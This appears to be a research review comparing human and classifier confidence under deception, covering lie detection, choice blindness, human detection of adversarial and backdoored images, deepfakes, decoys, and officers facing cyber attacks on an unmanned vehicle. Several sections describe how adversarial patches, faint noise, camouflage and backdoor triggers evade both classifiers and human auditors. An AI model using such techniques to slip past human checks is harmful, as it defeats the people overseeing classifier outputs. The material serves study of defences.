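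This looks like a failure of self-knowledge, but with such weak evidence even perfect self-knowledge would hardly show up. In the standard signal detection model, a judge who favours neither answer decides by which side of a dividing line the evidence falls on. If x is the distance from that line, in units of spread, then

chance of being right = 1 / [1 + exp(−d′ × x)]

With a d′ of 0.24, the chance of being right is 56% at a distance of 1 and 62% at a distance of 2. Only about one judgment in twenty lies farther out than 2, so an ideal judge would give nearly every answer a confidence between 50% and 62%. That judge's confidence and accuracy would correlate at only about 0.07 across answers.

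So a correlation near zero is weak evidence that people monitor themselves badly. Their general level of confidence is a better reason for concern. In Kassin and colleagues' second confession experiment, investigators rated their confidence at about 7 out of 10 but performed no better than chance. That rating suggests they thought they were doing clearly better than chance, though it isn't equivalent to a probability of 70%.

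*Confidence Can Be Used to Discriminate Between Accurate and Inaccurate Lie Decisions* also criticizes the older studies, but for comparing judges with each other. Suppose two judges are each right 60% of the time. One gives confidence ratings of 6 and 8, and the other gives 3 and 5. Comparing the two judges shows no link between confidence and accuracy, even if each is right more often when giving the higher rating. When the paper compared decisions instead, high-confidence decisions were more accurate than low-confidence ones.

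Against relying on this, Volz and colleagues later found no relation on any measure they tried. The two findings may still be compatible, because signal detection theory predicts a link only to the extent that people can tell lies from truths. At a d′ of 0.24, the link would be so weak that a single study could easily miss it.

#### Belief and confidence

DePaulo and colleagues also found that people were more confident when they judged a message to be true, whether or not it was. People who believe a lie therefore tend to be more confident than people who detect it. People were also more confident about messages that were actually true than about lies, so lies seemed to lower confidence to some extent.

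A smaller experiment, reported in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Experiential Criteria for Lie Detection Through a Videotaped Interview* (Curci, Lanciano and colleagues, 2019), found no such drop. Fifty people each watched ten interviews of about three minutes in which someone described a real or an invented holiday. They correctly classified 60% of the truth-tellers but only 46% of the liars. Their average confidence was 6.90 out of 10 for truth-tellers and 6.93 for liars.

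In Curci and colleagues' experiment, more confident people tended to judge truth-tellers more accurately (a correlation of 0.30) and liars less accurately (−0.32). This would happen if confident people believed more of what they heard but were no better or worse at telling truths from lies.

By contrast, *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* found that more confident interviewers were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.47. The 22 interviewers questioned the suspects themselves, which perhaps gave them better evidence about their own performance. But they averaged only about four interviews each, so their individual accuracy scores are very rough, and the researchers called the result surprising. The interviewers identified only 40% of the guilty suspects.

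*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) discusses two explanations for people's poor accuracy. They may rely on the wrong signs, or liars may behave so much like truth-tellers that there is little to detect. An observer who knew the signs were weak would be unsure, but one with a firm and mistaken idea of how liars behave could be very sure. Bond and DePaulo describe such an idea, that a liar is tormented, fidgets and avoids eye contact. A calm liar doesn't fit it, so the observer has what feels like a good reason to believe him.

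### False feedback about one's own choice

Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, gave 30 people false information about something they had just done. Each participant watched half-transparent images of a face and a spiral, one on top of the other, and chose which to concentrate on. The images faded in and out in turn, so a program could estimate from scalp electrodes which one the person was attending to.

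After five seconds, the screen showed the face or the spiral for half a second as feedback. On 75% of trials the feedback matched the program's estimate, and on the other 25% it showed the other picture. Participants then reported which picture they had chosen and rated their confidence on a four-step scale. The researchers had told them that the feedback could sometimes be deceptive. The table shows how often the reports were "right", meaning that they matched the program's estimate.

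| Feedback | All reports | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 71% | 80% | 58% |
| Deceptive | 57% | 46% | 66% |

If these averages came from a single person, the AUROC of that person's confidence would be about 0.63 after informative feedback and 0.40 after deceptive feedback. False information can therefore reverse the ranking in people as well as in machines, although this reversal is much milder than the one Khanmohammadi and colleagues produced in vision-language models.

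Looking only at overall accuracy could hide the problem. With deceptive feedback on a quarter of trials, we can infer from the figures that participants were right about 73% of the time when sure and 60% when unsure. Confidence would therefore look like a useful guide to accuracy, even though participants were right less often when sure than when unsure on the deceptive trials.

Rebouillat and colleagues suggest that the reversal occurs because people combine their own evidence with the feedback and give more weight to whichever seems more reliable. Consistent with this, participants were more likely to follow deceptive feedback when the brain signal distinguishing the two pictures was weak and variable. Among the reports that agreed with the feedback, confidence was highest where the signal was least consistent. People with little evidence of their own seem to have taken both their answer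 and their confidence from the feedback.

However, the program's errors may account for part of the result. In the training phase, it identified the attended picture about 78% of the time. Suppose a participant concentrates on the face, the program wrongly picks the spiral, and the trial calls for deceptive feedback. The screen then shows the face, which is correct. She reports "face" with high confidence because the feedback agrees with her, and the researchers count this as a confident mistake.

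If the program was wrong on 22% of trials in the main experiment too, such cases could make up about half of the 43% of reports counted as wrong after deceptive feedback. They can't explain everything, because the feedback did change what people reported. Among the sixteen participants who also completed trials without feedback, informative feedback raised accuracy relative to those trials and deceptive feedback lowered it. The researchers also checked that the strength of the brain signal was about the same whether the program was right or wrong. That supports their account of weak evidence but doesn't show how much of the reversal in confidence would remain without the program's errors.

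The experiment resembles enemy deception because the false information came through a channel that was usually right, and people followed it despite a warning. An operator reading a position from a satellite receiver is in a similar situation. But the participants were judging their own attention rather than an external object, and the deceptive trials were chosen at random. An enemy could choose moments when operators have the least evidence of their own, such as at night or under heavy cloud. If Rebouillat and colleagues are right, a deceived operator would also be most confident at those moments.

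### Doubt without noticing

The feedback experiment is a variant of choice blindness, a method in which researchers secretly replace a person's choice with another and ask them to justify the replacement. In the original version, people picked the more attractive of two faces, and many then explained why they preferred a photograph they had rejected. Rebouillat and colleagues describe a later study in which people noticed many more of these swaps when the experimenter seemed incompetent or the equipment seemed faulty. Levine's truth-default theory would predict that cues like these trigger suspicion.

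Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, looked for signs of doubt in people who hadn't noticed that their answers had been changed. Before Argentina's 2015 presidential election, people marked on a website how much they agreed with 12 political statements, then saw four of their answers again. For 2,472 of those who completed the survey, the website had moved two of the four answers to the opposite side of the scale. Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, then said whether they wanted to change it.

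Rieznik and colleagues counted an altered answer as detected if the participant wanted to change it. Participants failed to detect 55% of the altered answers, and 816 people detected neither of theirs. Of these, 492 (60%) were less confident in their two altered answers than in their two genuine ones. If this means that they rated both altered answers lower than both genuine ones, chance alone would produce that result in only one person in six. The published significance test fits this strict reading rather than a comparison that chance would produce half the time.

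But the altered answers also differed from the genuine ones in strength of agreement, which itself affects confidence. The website always placed the altered answers near the middle of the scale, at 40 or 60 out of 100. Rieznik and colleagues therefore made a second comparison using only genuine answers near those two points. Average confidence was 80.4 for these genuine answers and 74.2 for the undetected altered ones. This comparison is better evidence than the first, and it suggests that the alteration lowered confidence by only about six points.

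It is less certain that participants were really unaware. Someone might notice that an answer looked odd and still leave it unchanged, or decide on reflection that they preferred it. Rieznik and colleagues acknowledge that they use "unconscious" to mean only that people's actions showed no awareness.

In a face-to-face version with 56 people, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to switch the questionnaires. Participants noticed something wrong with 40% of the altered answers they had to justify. They attributed the discrepancies to their own mistakes, and nobody suspected a trick. By Bobko and colleagues' definition, they were uncertain but not suspicious, because they never considered that someone had interfered.

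The two experiments seem to disagree, since undetected deception lowered confidence in one and went with higher confidence in the other. Rebouillat and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on how good a person's own evidence is:

- With strong evidence, people notice the deception.
- With moderate evidence, they accept the false information but feel less sure than usual.
- With weak evidence, they accept it confidently.

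Political opinions held with moderate conviction could fall in the middle range, which would explain the six-point drop. This explanation came after the results, and neither study tested it by deliberately giving the same people stronger and weaker evidence. Rieznik and colleagues detected the six-point gap by averaging more than 3,000 ratings, but an operator who rates one answer at 74 cannot know that it would otherwise have been 80.

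### Ambiguous news

Guigon and colleagues studied confidence and how people act on it. They showed 258 students 48 short news items each, some true and some false, and asked for the chances out of 100 that an item was true or false. Payments rewarded honest probabilities. The students then said whether they wanted to receive more information about the item after the experiment, and bid up to 25 units of the experiment's currency to have that choice carried out.

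The students were right 51.6% of the time: 64% on true items and 39% on false ones. Their confidence explained about 0.1% of the variation in whether they were right. That isn't surprising, because Guigon and colleagues chose items on which people would perform at chance. The items also came from sources that did not intend to deceive, so the study concerns falsehood more than deception.

Some features of the items made the students confidently wrong. They tended to believe statements that were precise and seemed unlikely to divide opinion, and to disbelieve vague or divisive ones, but true and false items in this collection didn't differ significantly in either respect. Students could therefore confidently reject a true item because it was vague, or confidently believe a false one because it was precise, which a forger could exploit by adding exact details.

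Low confidence did make the students more cautious. They asked for more information 42% of the time overall. The odds of asking were about six times as high at the lowest confidence as at the highest for items they had judged false, and about two and a half times as high for items they had judged true. More confident students also paid more to avoid receiving further information.

The students appropriately held back when they were less confident, but their confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right. As a result, they sought help with many items they had judged correctly and didn't seek it for many they had judged wrongly. A rule requiring operators to seek a second source when unsure would have the same weakness, unless the deception itself made them less sure.

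### Professionals

Bond and DePaulo compared ordinary people with police officers, judges, psychiatrists, auditors and others whose work exposes them to lies. In 20 comparisons where both groups judged the same statements, the professionals were no more accurate. The non-professionals led by 0.025 standard deviations, which wasn't significant. Across studies that tested only one group, professionals led by about one percentage point, but this lead disappeared once Bond and DePaulo adjusted for other differences between the studies.

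Professional experience can make people more confident. In a study by Kassin and colleagues, investigators were more confident than students but no more accurate. One likely reason is that investigators get little feedback. An investigator who wrongly believes a suspect may never find out, so the mistake doesn't lower his confidence.

Some training does seem to improve accuracy. Curci and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Hauch and colleagues in which training people to attend to what a speaker says moderately improved their lie detection, while training them to attend to tone and manner made little difference. Better detection should also make confidence more informative, because people would have more evidence to base it on. But a course on nervous gestures may raise people's confidence without improving their accuracy.

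### From liars to decoys

An analyst looking for decoys may have better evidence than someone watching a stranger talk. The people in Bond and DePaulo's studies had to decide without gathering further information. Outside the laboratory, people usually discover lies days, weeks or months later, through physical evidence or from someone else. An analyst can often gather such evidence before she answers. If that raises her d′ well above 0.24, her confidence may be useful, as confidence is in ordinary visual tasks.

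A well-made decoy can make that confidence misleading, even if her metacognition is sound. Suppose the evidence from real launchers averages 1 unit on the "launcher" side of her dividing line, and the evidence from trucks averages 1 unit on the other side. Her confidence grows with the distance from the line, so it is a good guide to whether she is right as long as she sees only launchers and trucks.

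The enemy then adds decoys that produce the same evidence as real launchers. She accepts 84% of them, and the evidence for those lies on average 1.3 units from the line, compared with 0.5 units for the 16% she rejects. So she is surer when a decoy fools her than when it doesn't. An attack on a classifier raises its confidence in the error in much the same way. Crude decoys that looked more like trucks would have the opposite effect, because the few that fooled her would leave her unsure.

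This is also why an analyst's M-ratio on genuine pictures wouldn't predict how she would do with decoys. The ratio measures how well she uses the evidence she has to set her confidence, and a good decoy corrupts that evidence before she sees it.

False sensor data may be even harder to detect. The operator sees a forged position signal as a number on a screen, and unless he can see a landmark or consult a second instrument, he has no independent evidence to compare it with. This is closest to the weak-evidence condition in Rebouillat and colleagues' experiment, in which people adopted the false feedback with the most confidence. But their participants saw the feedback for only half a second and had a few moments to answer. An operator who follows a position over several minutes may notice that it has jumped or that the vehicle seems to be moving at an impossible speed.

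## People and classifiers shown the same manipulated images

An attacker adds faint noise to a photograph of a launcher, and a classifier labels it a truck with 99.5% confidence. An analyst who looks at the same photograph will almost certainly still see a launcher, but she may not realize that an attack took place. She is rightly as confident in her answer as she would be without the noise, since the answer is correct.

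A person shown a manipulated image may name the right object despite the attack, notice that someone has altered the image, or become less confident. These outcomes are easy to confuse, but any of them can happen without the others. An analyst might notice speckles and blame a bad camera, or mistake a decoy for a launcher but feel only 60% sure. Most experiments with altered images measure just one of the three outcomes, and it is rarely confidence.

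### Noticing an alteration

In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) used 20 published attacks to alter pictures and asked computer science students to look for the altered ones, as an auditor would. Half of the attacks targeted a finished classifier. The other half were backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with a classifier while it is being made so that it responds to a hidden trigger, such as a small square in the corner of a picture. The students returned 1,526 questionnaires, each with about 20 pictures or pairs of pictures.

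One group saw each picture beside its original. Another saw three untouched sample pictures from the same collection, and a third had nothing to compare with. The last two columns of the table give sensitivity and criterion, calculated from the average rates using the formulas in the first section.

| Material for comparison | Altered pictures flagged | Untouched pictures flagged | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
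|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 75.9% | 5.2% | 2.33 | 0.46 |
| Three untouched samples | 62.2% | 12.5% | 1.46 | 0.42 |
| Nothing | 67.9% | 23.7% | 1.18 | 0.13 |

Students without samples flagged more of the altered pictures than students with samples did. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence against the common claim that attacks easily fool people who don't know the material. But the students without samples also flagged almost twice as many untouched pictures. They were more inclined to call any picture suspicious, and their lower d′ means they were somewhat worse at telling altered pictures from untouched ones.

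Poor picture quality caused many of the false alarms. On one collection of small digits with coloured backgrounds, students given no samples flagged 48.8% of the untouched pictures. On larger photographs, the rate stayed below 5.5% in all three groups. An analyst with sharp pictures might therefore raise fewer false alarms than the participants did on average.

How often students flagged manipulated pictures depended heavily on the kind of attack. They flagged about nine in ten pictures with a visible patch, whether or not they had the original. For attacks that spread faint noise over the whole picture to fool an already trained classifier, they flagged 62% with the original and 49% with only samples. For one attack that slightly warps the picture, students with only samples flagged 17.8%, not far above the 12.5% of untouched pictures they flagged by mistake.

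Another attack used an Instagram colour filter as the trigger. Students noticed the filter 98.6% of the time when they saw the photograph beside the original, but only 33% to 39% of the time when they saw it alone, since a filtered photograph looks natural. An intelligence analyst who receives a doctored picture will seldom have the original to compare it with.

#### Attacks too faint to see

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested how noticeable an attack is at different strengths. They showed 330 people recruited online examples of untouched and altered bird photographs. Each person then judged 50 photographs, showing ten birds in five versions each. One version was untouched, and in the other four the attack could change each colour value by up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 levels out of 255.

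People identified more than 80% of the altered photographs at 8 levels and more than half at 4 levels, but they almost always missed the weakest attack. That attack was more than enough to defeat a standard network, whose accuracy on the same collection of birds fell from 73.7% to 0.15% at 1 level and to zero at 2. An attacker can therefore fool such a network with changes far too weak for people to notice.

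Adversarial training makes classifiers harder to fool. One network trained on attacked pictures still classified 44% of the birds correctly at 1 level and 21% at 4 levels. Its accuracy fell to 6% at 8 levels, but most people could see that something was wrong with those pictures. A robust classifier could therefore protect against weaker attacks, and a watchful person against stronger ones. However, the same network classified only 53% of untouched birds correctly, about 20 points fewer than the ordinary one.

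A patch can be hard to see too. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, designed an attack that changes only one square covering 14% of the picture. The attack looks for a place where the classifier is vulnerable and texture will hide the changes, then varies the brightness of the pixels there while keeping their basic colour.

Dutta and Zhang showed 28 people with a background in machine learning 20 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one attacked picture. Participants could answer that the left picture, the right picture, both or neither looked attacked. They identified the attacked picture 4.2% of the time with the new patch and 94.5% of the time with a simpler patch that only limited the change to each colour value to 16 levels. In the main tests on everyday photographs, the attack aimed for the label "toaster", and when it succeeded, the classifier's average confidence in that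 label was 84%.

Random guesses between left and right would have been correct half the time, so participants must have seldom picked a side for the new patch. They might have done better if the researchers had made them guess. But an operator's job is to raise an alarm, and by that standard the participants noticed almost nothing, even though most of them already knew about adversarial attacks.

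#### Attacks that look natural

An attacker can also leave the change visible but make it look innocent. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020) disguised attacks as stains, snow and faded paint on a stop sign, or as posters on a wall behind a van. They asked 130 people online to judge whether pictures, shown one at a time, were "natural and realistic". People called the pictures natural 19.0% of the time when the attack was an ordinary patch, 77.3% when it was faint noise of up to 16 levels, and 80.7% when it was disguised.

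There was no score for untouched pictures, so it is hard to know how close 80.7% is to the rate for a genuine photograph. The disguise matters more outdoors, because a camera doesn't reliably pick up faint noise. When Duan and colleagues printed their attacks and photographed the prints, the noise attack that made a wood texture register as a street sign needed changes of up to 128 levels, which anyone can see. An enemy painting a pattern on a real vehicle would likely face the same problem, and could solve it by making the pattern look like mud or rust. An analyst would see the mud but wouldn't be suspicious under Bobko and colleagues' definition, because dirt on a truck gives her no reason to think anyone means harm.

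#### People who knew what to look for

The results for faint noise seem to conflict. People in Redgrave and Czajka's study recognised more than 80% of alterations at 8 levels, while people in Duan and colleagues' camouflage study called pictures with twice as much noise unnatural only 23% of the time. The studies used different pictures and covered different areas with noise, but the question people were asked probably mattered too. Redgrave and Czajka had shown people what an alteration looked like and asked them to find more, whereas Duan and colleagues asked only whether a picture looked natural.

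All four studies required people to examine the pictures. Alterations were also common, appearing in four out of five of the bird photographs, in every pair in the invisible-patch study, and in nine out of ten pairs when Liu and colleagues' students had the originals. An operator might see only one attacked picture in thousands, and people become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare.

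If altered pictures were rare, the students with three samples might raise their criterion by 1. With the same d′ of 1.46, they would then flag about 25% of altered pictures instead of 62%. Someone who counts vehicles for a living and has never heard of adversarial attacks might flag even fewer. The published rates are therefore best read as how often people can notice alterations when they try.

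None of the four studies asked people how sure they were, either of what the pictures showed or of whether someone had altered them.

### Guessing the machine's answer

Faint noise leaves the real object clearly visible, so people unsurprisingly still recognise it. The fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved contain no real object. A network might label a golden blob "bagel" with near certainty, and the usual assumption was that a person would not see a bagel in it.

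In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) challenged that assumption. They told people that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess what it had answered. In the first of eight experiments, participants saw 48 of the fooling images, each with the machine's label and a label taken from another image. They chose the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and 98% of them did better than chance. When all 48 labels were available at once, 88% of people still did better than chance. Another group, asked only "What is this?", did about as well.

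Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to a machine's mistakes. If so, an operator might be able to look at an odd pattern and predict how a classifier would label it.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to how Zhou and Firestone counted agreement. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, someone guessing at random would match the machine about once. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing. The average participant matched the machine on about 10% of the pictures, well above the 2% expected from guessing, but none of the 335 people in the two versions of the experiment matched it on as many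 as half.

Dujmović and colleagues also objected that the wrong labels had been too easy to rule out. For example, a network labels one fooling image "volcano", and the image contains a bright orange curve, so "volcano" is the obvious choice over "computer keyboard". They instead offered "volcano" alongside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which could include a bright orange curve. Across ten images with such competing labels, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing. They chose it 49.8% of the time when the wrong labels were picked at random. The network had chosen each label from all 1,000 of its categories with more than 99% confidence.

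The researchers picked the competing labels by eye to be difficult, so 28.5% is a harsh estimate. But the result fits their view that people had been eliminating labels by colour and shape. In another experiment, they used 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. People offered competing labels chose the networks' label less often than they would have by guessing.

Both sides could be right about different tasks. Zhou and Firestone's results suggest that intuition could help someone who already suspects that a speed-limit sign has been altered, since there are only a few plausible wrong answers to consider. Intuition is much less likely to help an operator who has to think of the machine's answer unaided.

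#### Looking like a volcano

Neither set of experiments shows that people would be fooled by these images, because participants had to choose from the labels provided. Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. Similarly, a person can pick "volcano" for an orange curve without believing that the picture shows a volcano. Given a free choice of answer, she would probably call it an orange curve. A standard classifier can't make that distinction because it has to divide all its probability among its categories.

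Zhou and Firestone also suggest that softmax could make people look very confident if applied to a whole group's answers. Suppose 40 out of 100 people choose "volcano" and 20 choose each of the other three labels, so most people chose something else. Softmax applied to those vote counts gives "volcano" practically 100%, because it treats a lead of 20 votes as a score gap of 20. This is a good reason not to compare a network's 99% directly with anything people reported in these experiments. A fair comparison would have let people reject all the labels or give a probability for each.

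### A fraction of a second

People may do worse when they have very little time. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people photographs for about 63 milliseconds each, then a rapid series of scrambled patterns to interrupt further processing. Participants then chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog".

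The researchers designed each alteration to fool ten networks at once. They also blurred the networks' input roughly as the eye does, so that the attack couldn't rely on details people can't see. The changes were up to 32 levels, large enough to be visible but too small to hide the animal. As a control, they flipped the noise upside down, which spoils the attack but degrades the picture about as much.

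In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), people's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher on attacked pictures than on pictures with the upside-down noise. The attacks had a far greater effect on networks, succeeding 57% to 89% of the time even on two test networks that the attacker hadn't used to design the alterations.

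Elsayed and colleagues measured how quickly people answered. They didn't ask about confidence, but people tend to answer faster when they feel sure. When the right answer was available, people tended to be slower on manipulated pictures, although only two of the comparisons were statistically significant. In a separate test, both available answers were wrong. For example, people might have to choose between "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane altered to look more like a dog. They chose the answer the picture had been altered to suggest more than half the time, and this bias was clear among their fastest answers but not among their slowest.

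Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the attack lowered confidence when features of the real animal competed with the false ones, and raised it when there was no right answer to compete. Lu and colleagues gave much the same explanation for why networks can be more confident about unknown objects than about hard pictures of known ones. If this explanation also applies to people, an operator who glimpses a strange object and has to call it either "launcher" or "truck" could make a fast, confident mistake. But response time is only a rough substitute for a confidence rating, and people may answer quickly for other reasons.

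Elsayed and colleagues report that the same alterations generally didn't change what people saw when they could look for as long as they liked. In a version of the cat and dog test without a time limit, Veerabadran and colleagues still found errors on 13.5% of attacked pictures, compared with 8.9% of pictures with upside-down noise. They note that the noise may simply have covered some of the details people needed.

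They also looked for weaker effects that don't depend on covering anything. In three experiments with almost 400 people each, participants compared two slightly different alterations of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. They had unlimited time, and the photograph often showed something else. People chose the version that networks scored as more cat-like about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. The bias grew with the strength of the alteration, which ranged from 2 to 16 levels.

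So an alteration can influence people who would dismiss it as harmless noise, if they noticed it at all. The influence was small, even though the two versions were nearly identical and gave people little else to judge by. An effect of that size seems very unlikely to make an analyst mistake a truck for a launcher.

### Doubt about ordinary pictures

Researchers have compared human and machine uncertainty directly, but on pictures not altered to deceive. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 human judgments on the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, about 51 per picture. Participants had no time limit and chose one of ten categories. If 30 people call a blurry animal a cat and 20 call it a dog, the picture's label becomes 60% cat and 40% dog.

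This measures disagreement between people, not an individual's doubt. The 30 people who said "cat" might each have been certain. Or all 50 could have said "cat" while feeling only 60% sure, which would have made the label 100% cat.

Even so, training on the mixed labels made networks less overconfident. Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of network once with a single right answer for each picture and once with the percentage of people who chose each label. The networks trained on the percentages were far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

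The improvement was greatest on unfamiliar images. One test used animals and vehicles that were related to the training categories but not the same, such as zebras, which counted as horses. Accuracy rose only from 49.4% to 51.4%, but the geometric mean of the probability given to the right category rose from about 6% to about 17%. On ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures it rose from about 50% to 61%. When the networks made a mistake, they now gave the right category a higher probability. Peterson and colleagues also report that training on human percentages made networks more resistant to attacks, though a network can be harder to fool and still be very confident when an attack succeeds.

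Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, asked whether people and neural networks are uncertain about the same pictures. They expected a strong link. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of people's answers and of the networks' predicted probabilities, and tried six ways of training or adjusting the networks.

The highest correlation between human and network uncertainty was 0.24 on Peterson and colleagues' pictures, 0.35 on a collection of photographs with added noise, and 0.005, effectively zero, on a third collection. Even at 0.35, human uncertainty accounts for only about 12% of the variation in a network's uncertainty. Training on human percentages raised the three correlations to 0.34, 0.47 and 0.09.

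These figures may understate the link, because two of the collections had only about four to six judgments per picture. If 80% of people would call a picture a cat and 20% a dog, five judges will all say "cat" about a third of the time, and the picture will appear to cause no doubt. Random errors of this kind lower the correlation. But Peterson and colleagues' pictures had about 50 judgments each, and the correlation was still weak.

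A weak correlation between people's uncertainty and a network's doesn't show which is more useful. Mendes and colleagues worry that a system that passes its uncertain cases to people will pass on the wrong ones. But the mismatch could also help, because if people and networks are uncertain about different pictures, one may catch mistakes that the other makes confidently. That would be valuable under attack, but the study included no attacked pictures, so it can't show whether people's uncertainty stays the same when an attacker lowers the network's.

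### Pictures made to fool people

People do well against adversarial pictures partly because attackers design those pictures to fool machines. A deepfake is a picture, video or recording that a program has fabricated or altered, usually to convince human viewers. People's advantage over classifiers seems to disappear with deepfakes, at least for still faces.

In the earlier experiments that Pehlivanoglu and colleagues review, people either did no better than chance at telling fabricated faces from real ones or were right only 60% to 65% of the time, and they often overestimated their ability. In some studies, people rated fabricated faces as more real than photographs of actual people. Detection networks scored between 83% and 100% on still images. They can learn to recognise faint traces left by a particular generating program, even in a face that looks flawless to a person.

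Video gives people more cues than still images do. Their accuracy across studies ranged from 58% to 89%, compared with 80% to 90% for networks that examine each frame and 50% to 96% for programs that look for unnatural blinking, lip movements or signs of a pulse. In one experiment, people caught 71% of easy video fakes but only 25% of very difficult ones. Most of these figures come from separate studies with different material, so they don't show whether people or programs are more accurate. Groh and colleagues, however, tested people and a program on the same videos and found about the same accuracy, although some of the videos showed well-known politicians, whom people may have found easier to judge.

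Pehlivanoglu and colleagues made a closer comparison between people and the better of two detection programs, using still faces in one study and videos of strangers in the other. In the still-face study, 2,203 students each rated 200 pictures, half of them fabricated. The students couldn't answer during the first three seconds, which made careless clicking less likely.

Two features of that design affect what it can show about doubt. The researchers excluded fabricated faces with visible faults, such as warping, which removed the clues a person is most likely to notice but not necessarily the traces a program uses. Even if the program clearly outperformed people on these faces, it might not do so on cruder fakes. The ten-point scale from "fake" to "real" also has no middle value, so a student who couldn't tell still had to lean one way. A rating of 5 or 6 probably reflects doubt, but it isn't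 the same as declining to answer.

Decoys differ from attacked photographs and fabricated faces because they contain no noise or trace of a generating program for people to detect. How well people spot such photographs and faces is therefore only indirect evidence of how they would treat a decoy.

### Analysts and classifiers on the same decoys

The participants in these experiments were students, people recruited online and people who work with machine learning, and they looked at birds, household objects, faces and handwritten digits. No experiment showed the same decoys to trained imagery analysts and a classifier, recorded how confident each was, and allowed both to answer "cannot tell".

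A direct test would show analysts and the classifier real launchers and decoys photographed in similar conditions, record a probability for every answer, and compare how much confidence changes between launchers and decoys. Suppose analysts are on average 85% sure about real launchers and 70% sure about the decoys they accept as real, while the classifier gives 94% and 93%. The analysts' lower confidence would then help identify possible decoys in a way the classifier's would not, even if the decoys fooled both equally often. If the analysts' confidence also barely changed, their main advantage would have to come from noticing the deception or declining to answer.

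The analysts should judge the pictures twice, once with no other information and once with the thermal readings, weather records and reports they would normally have. Otherwise they could do well because they had more information, rather than because they were better at doubting what they saw. Decoys should also be rare, and the instructions shouldn't mention them. This makes the experiment slow and expensive, since an analyst might have to judge hundreds of ordinary pictures for every few decoys.

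## Military operators whose data or sensors have been tampered with

An attacker who breaks into a vehicle's controls or forges its position signal can deceive the operator without disguising any physical object. The operator sees a map, speed reading or database entry that looks ordinary but contains false data. Several experiments have put people, including serving Air Force officers, in this situation. They resemble an operator's real work more closely than tests with altered photographs do, but they mostly measured suspicion, detection or delay, and few recorded how sure participants were.

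### The truck at Wright-Patterson

In *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019) put 32 US Air Force officers through eight missions with an unmanned ground vehicle. Slides from SERC (2018), a research centre that works for the Pentagon, describe the vehicle as a remote-controlled truck at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. The missions ranged from training in the United States to a conflict in the Middle East. A monitoring program named Sentinel alerted the officer when it found signs of a cyber attack. In some missions it missed an attack, and in others it gave a false alert. The researchers measured how uncertain and suspicious the officers were, how far they suspected malice, and how long they took to decide.

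An alert alone did not raise officers' suspicion. Their suspicion rose when there was a real attack, with or without an alert. They seem to have relied more on the truck's behavior than on the alert. *Operator Suspicion and Decision Responses to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Ground Vehicle Systems* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper from the same group, treats an alert as a prompt to search more widely for information. Whether the officer then becomes suspicious would depend on what the officer finds.

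After false alerts, the researchers rated 95.3% of the officers' responses as highly desirable. Officers had much more trouble with missed attacks. They looked for more information, took longer and chose very different responses. The researchers rated 17.2% of these responses as less desirable and classed another 21.9% as over-reliance, which presumably means that the officer assumed nothing was wrong because Sentinel had not raised an alert.

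These percentages match 61, 11 and 14 out of 64 responses, the total if 32 officers each responded in two missions of each kind. If no response had both faults, 39 of the 64 responses to missed attacks (61%) had neither. So the officers' suspicion mostly arose when there was something to suspect, but it didn't reliably lead to a good decision.

The alarm in this experiment may have been unusually easy to overrule. The eight missions could have covered each combination of attack or no attack, alert or no alert, and two settings exactly once. If the researchers used that design, an alert was as likely without an attack as with one, and an officer who worked this out had good reason to ignore it. A monitor that was right 99 times out of 100 would be much harder to doubt, whether it sounded or stayed silent. That design would also have put attacks in half the missions, far more often than an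 operator would expect in service.

### Why suspicion went with worse performance

Across the experiment, more suspicious officers performed worse. This correlation can't settle whether the military should prefer more suspicious operators or less suspicious ones, a question SERC raises in its slides.

Part of the link comes from how Gay and colleagues defined performance, which included both the speed and the quality of the response. Suspicion leads people to look for more information, which takes time. An officer who spent an extra minute confirming an attack and then chose the best response would score lower because of the delay.

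The missions also differed in difficulty. A missed attack gives an officer reason to be suspicious and is hard to handle, so it could cause both high suspicion and poor performance even if neither affected the other. The invented figures below show how misleading the resulting correlation can be.

| Officer and mission | Suspicion | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Officer A, quiet mission | 2 | 90 |
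| Officer B, quiet mission | 3 | 92 |
| Officer A, missed attack | 6 | 55 |
| Officer B, missed attack | 7 | 60 |

Officer B is more suspicious than Officer A in both missions and performs better in both. Yet the correlation between suspicion and performance across the four rows is −0.94. Someone who saw only that figure might try to make Officer B more trusting, which would be a mistake if her suspicion was helping her.

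Poor performance may cause suspicion as well as result from it. In Calhoun and colleagues' convoy experiment, bad results made students suspicious. An officer struggling to control a truck may likewise start to wonder whether someone is interfering with it.

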